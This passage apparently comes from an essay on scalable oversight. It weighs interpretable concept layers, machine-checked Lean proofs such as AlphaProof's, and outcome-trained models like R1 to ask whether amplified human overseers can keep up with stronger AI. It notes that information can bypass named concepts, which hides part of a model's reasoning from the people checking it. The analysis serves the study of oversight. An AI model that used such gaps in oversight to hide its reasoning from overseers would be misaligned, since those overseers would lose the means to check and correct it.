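These are the developer's own results, but they are evidence against the idea that every requirement for human-understandable structure reduces performance more as models grow. They are less relevant to step-by-step reasoning. The layer shows that a medical concept raised the score of "fever", but the large network beneath it, which determined that the concept applied, is still opaque. Information that doesn't correspond to a named concept can also pass through *u* and ε. This probably helps keep the performance loss small, but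 an amplified overseer who has to put everything into questions and answers has no similar channel.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In formal mathematics, a person can check reasoning without understanding it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A single step may only replace *x* + 0 with *x*. Anyone who learns the rules can check any step, and the program checks them all. A reader has to trust only the program and the translation of the theorem into its formal language. If the translation is wrong, the program can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

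AI systems can write such proofs for hard problems. In 2024, AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton gave as their model case, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. People had first translated the problems into Lean.

In mathematics, there is no sign of a low limit on what a system can prove if the only requirement is that each step of its finished argument be small and checkable. The model can search for a proof by any method, and nobody has to follow the search. The restriction is much tighter if somebody must also understand the argument as a whole. A reader who checked one step per second of a million-step formal proof would finish in about 35 eight-hour days, knowing that every step was valid, but might still not know why the theorem is true or whether the same idea would work on the next problem.

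A tree of people trying to find such a proof would need that kind of understanding, or a substitute for it. Knowing that a proof breaks into tiny steps isn't enough to work out which steps to take. So although mathematics is good evidence that a weak checker can certify very strong work, it is poor evidence that people working in small pieces could have produced that work.

Training on results works best where the checker is exact and stays accurate however often it runs. Guo and colleagues expected machines trained this way to surpass people wherever a verifier can evaluate the result, but they regarded tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge. On those tasks, models trained on results are weaker, so an amplified overseer can keep up with them more easily.

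How much weaker depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other problems. R1's development gives an early indication. The training stage focused on reasoning raised the model's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of its answers to open-ended requests, both judged by another AI model, one score rose from 50.1% to 55.8% and the other fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.
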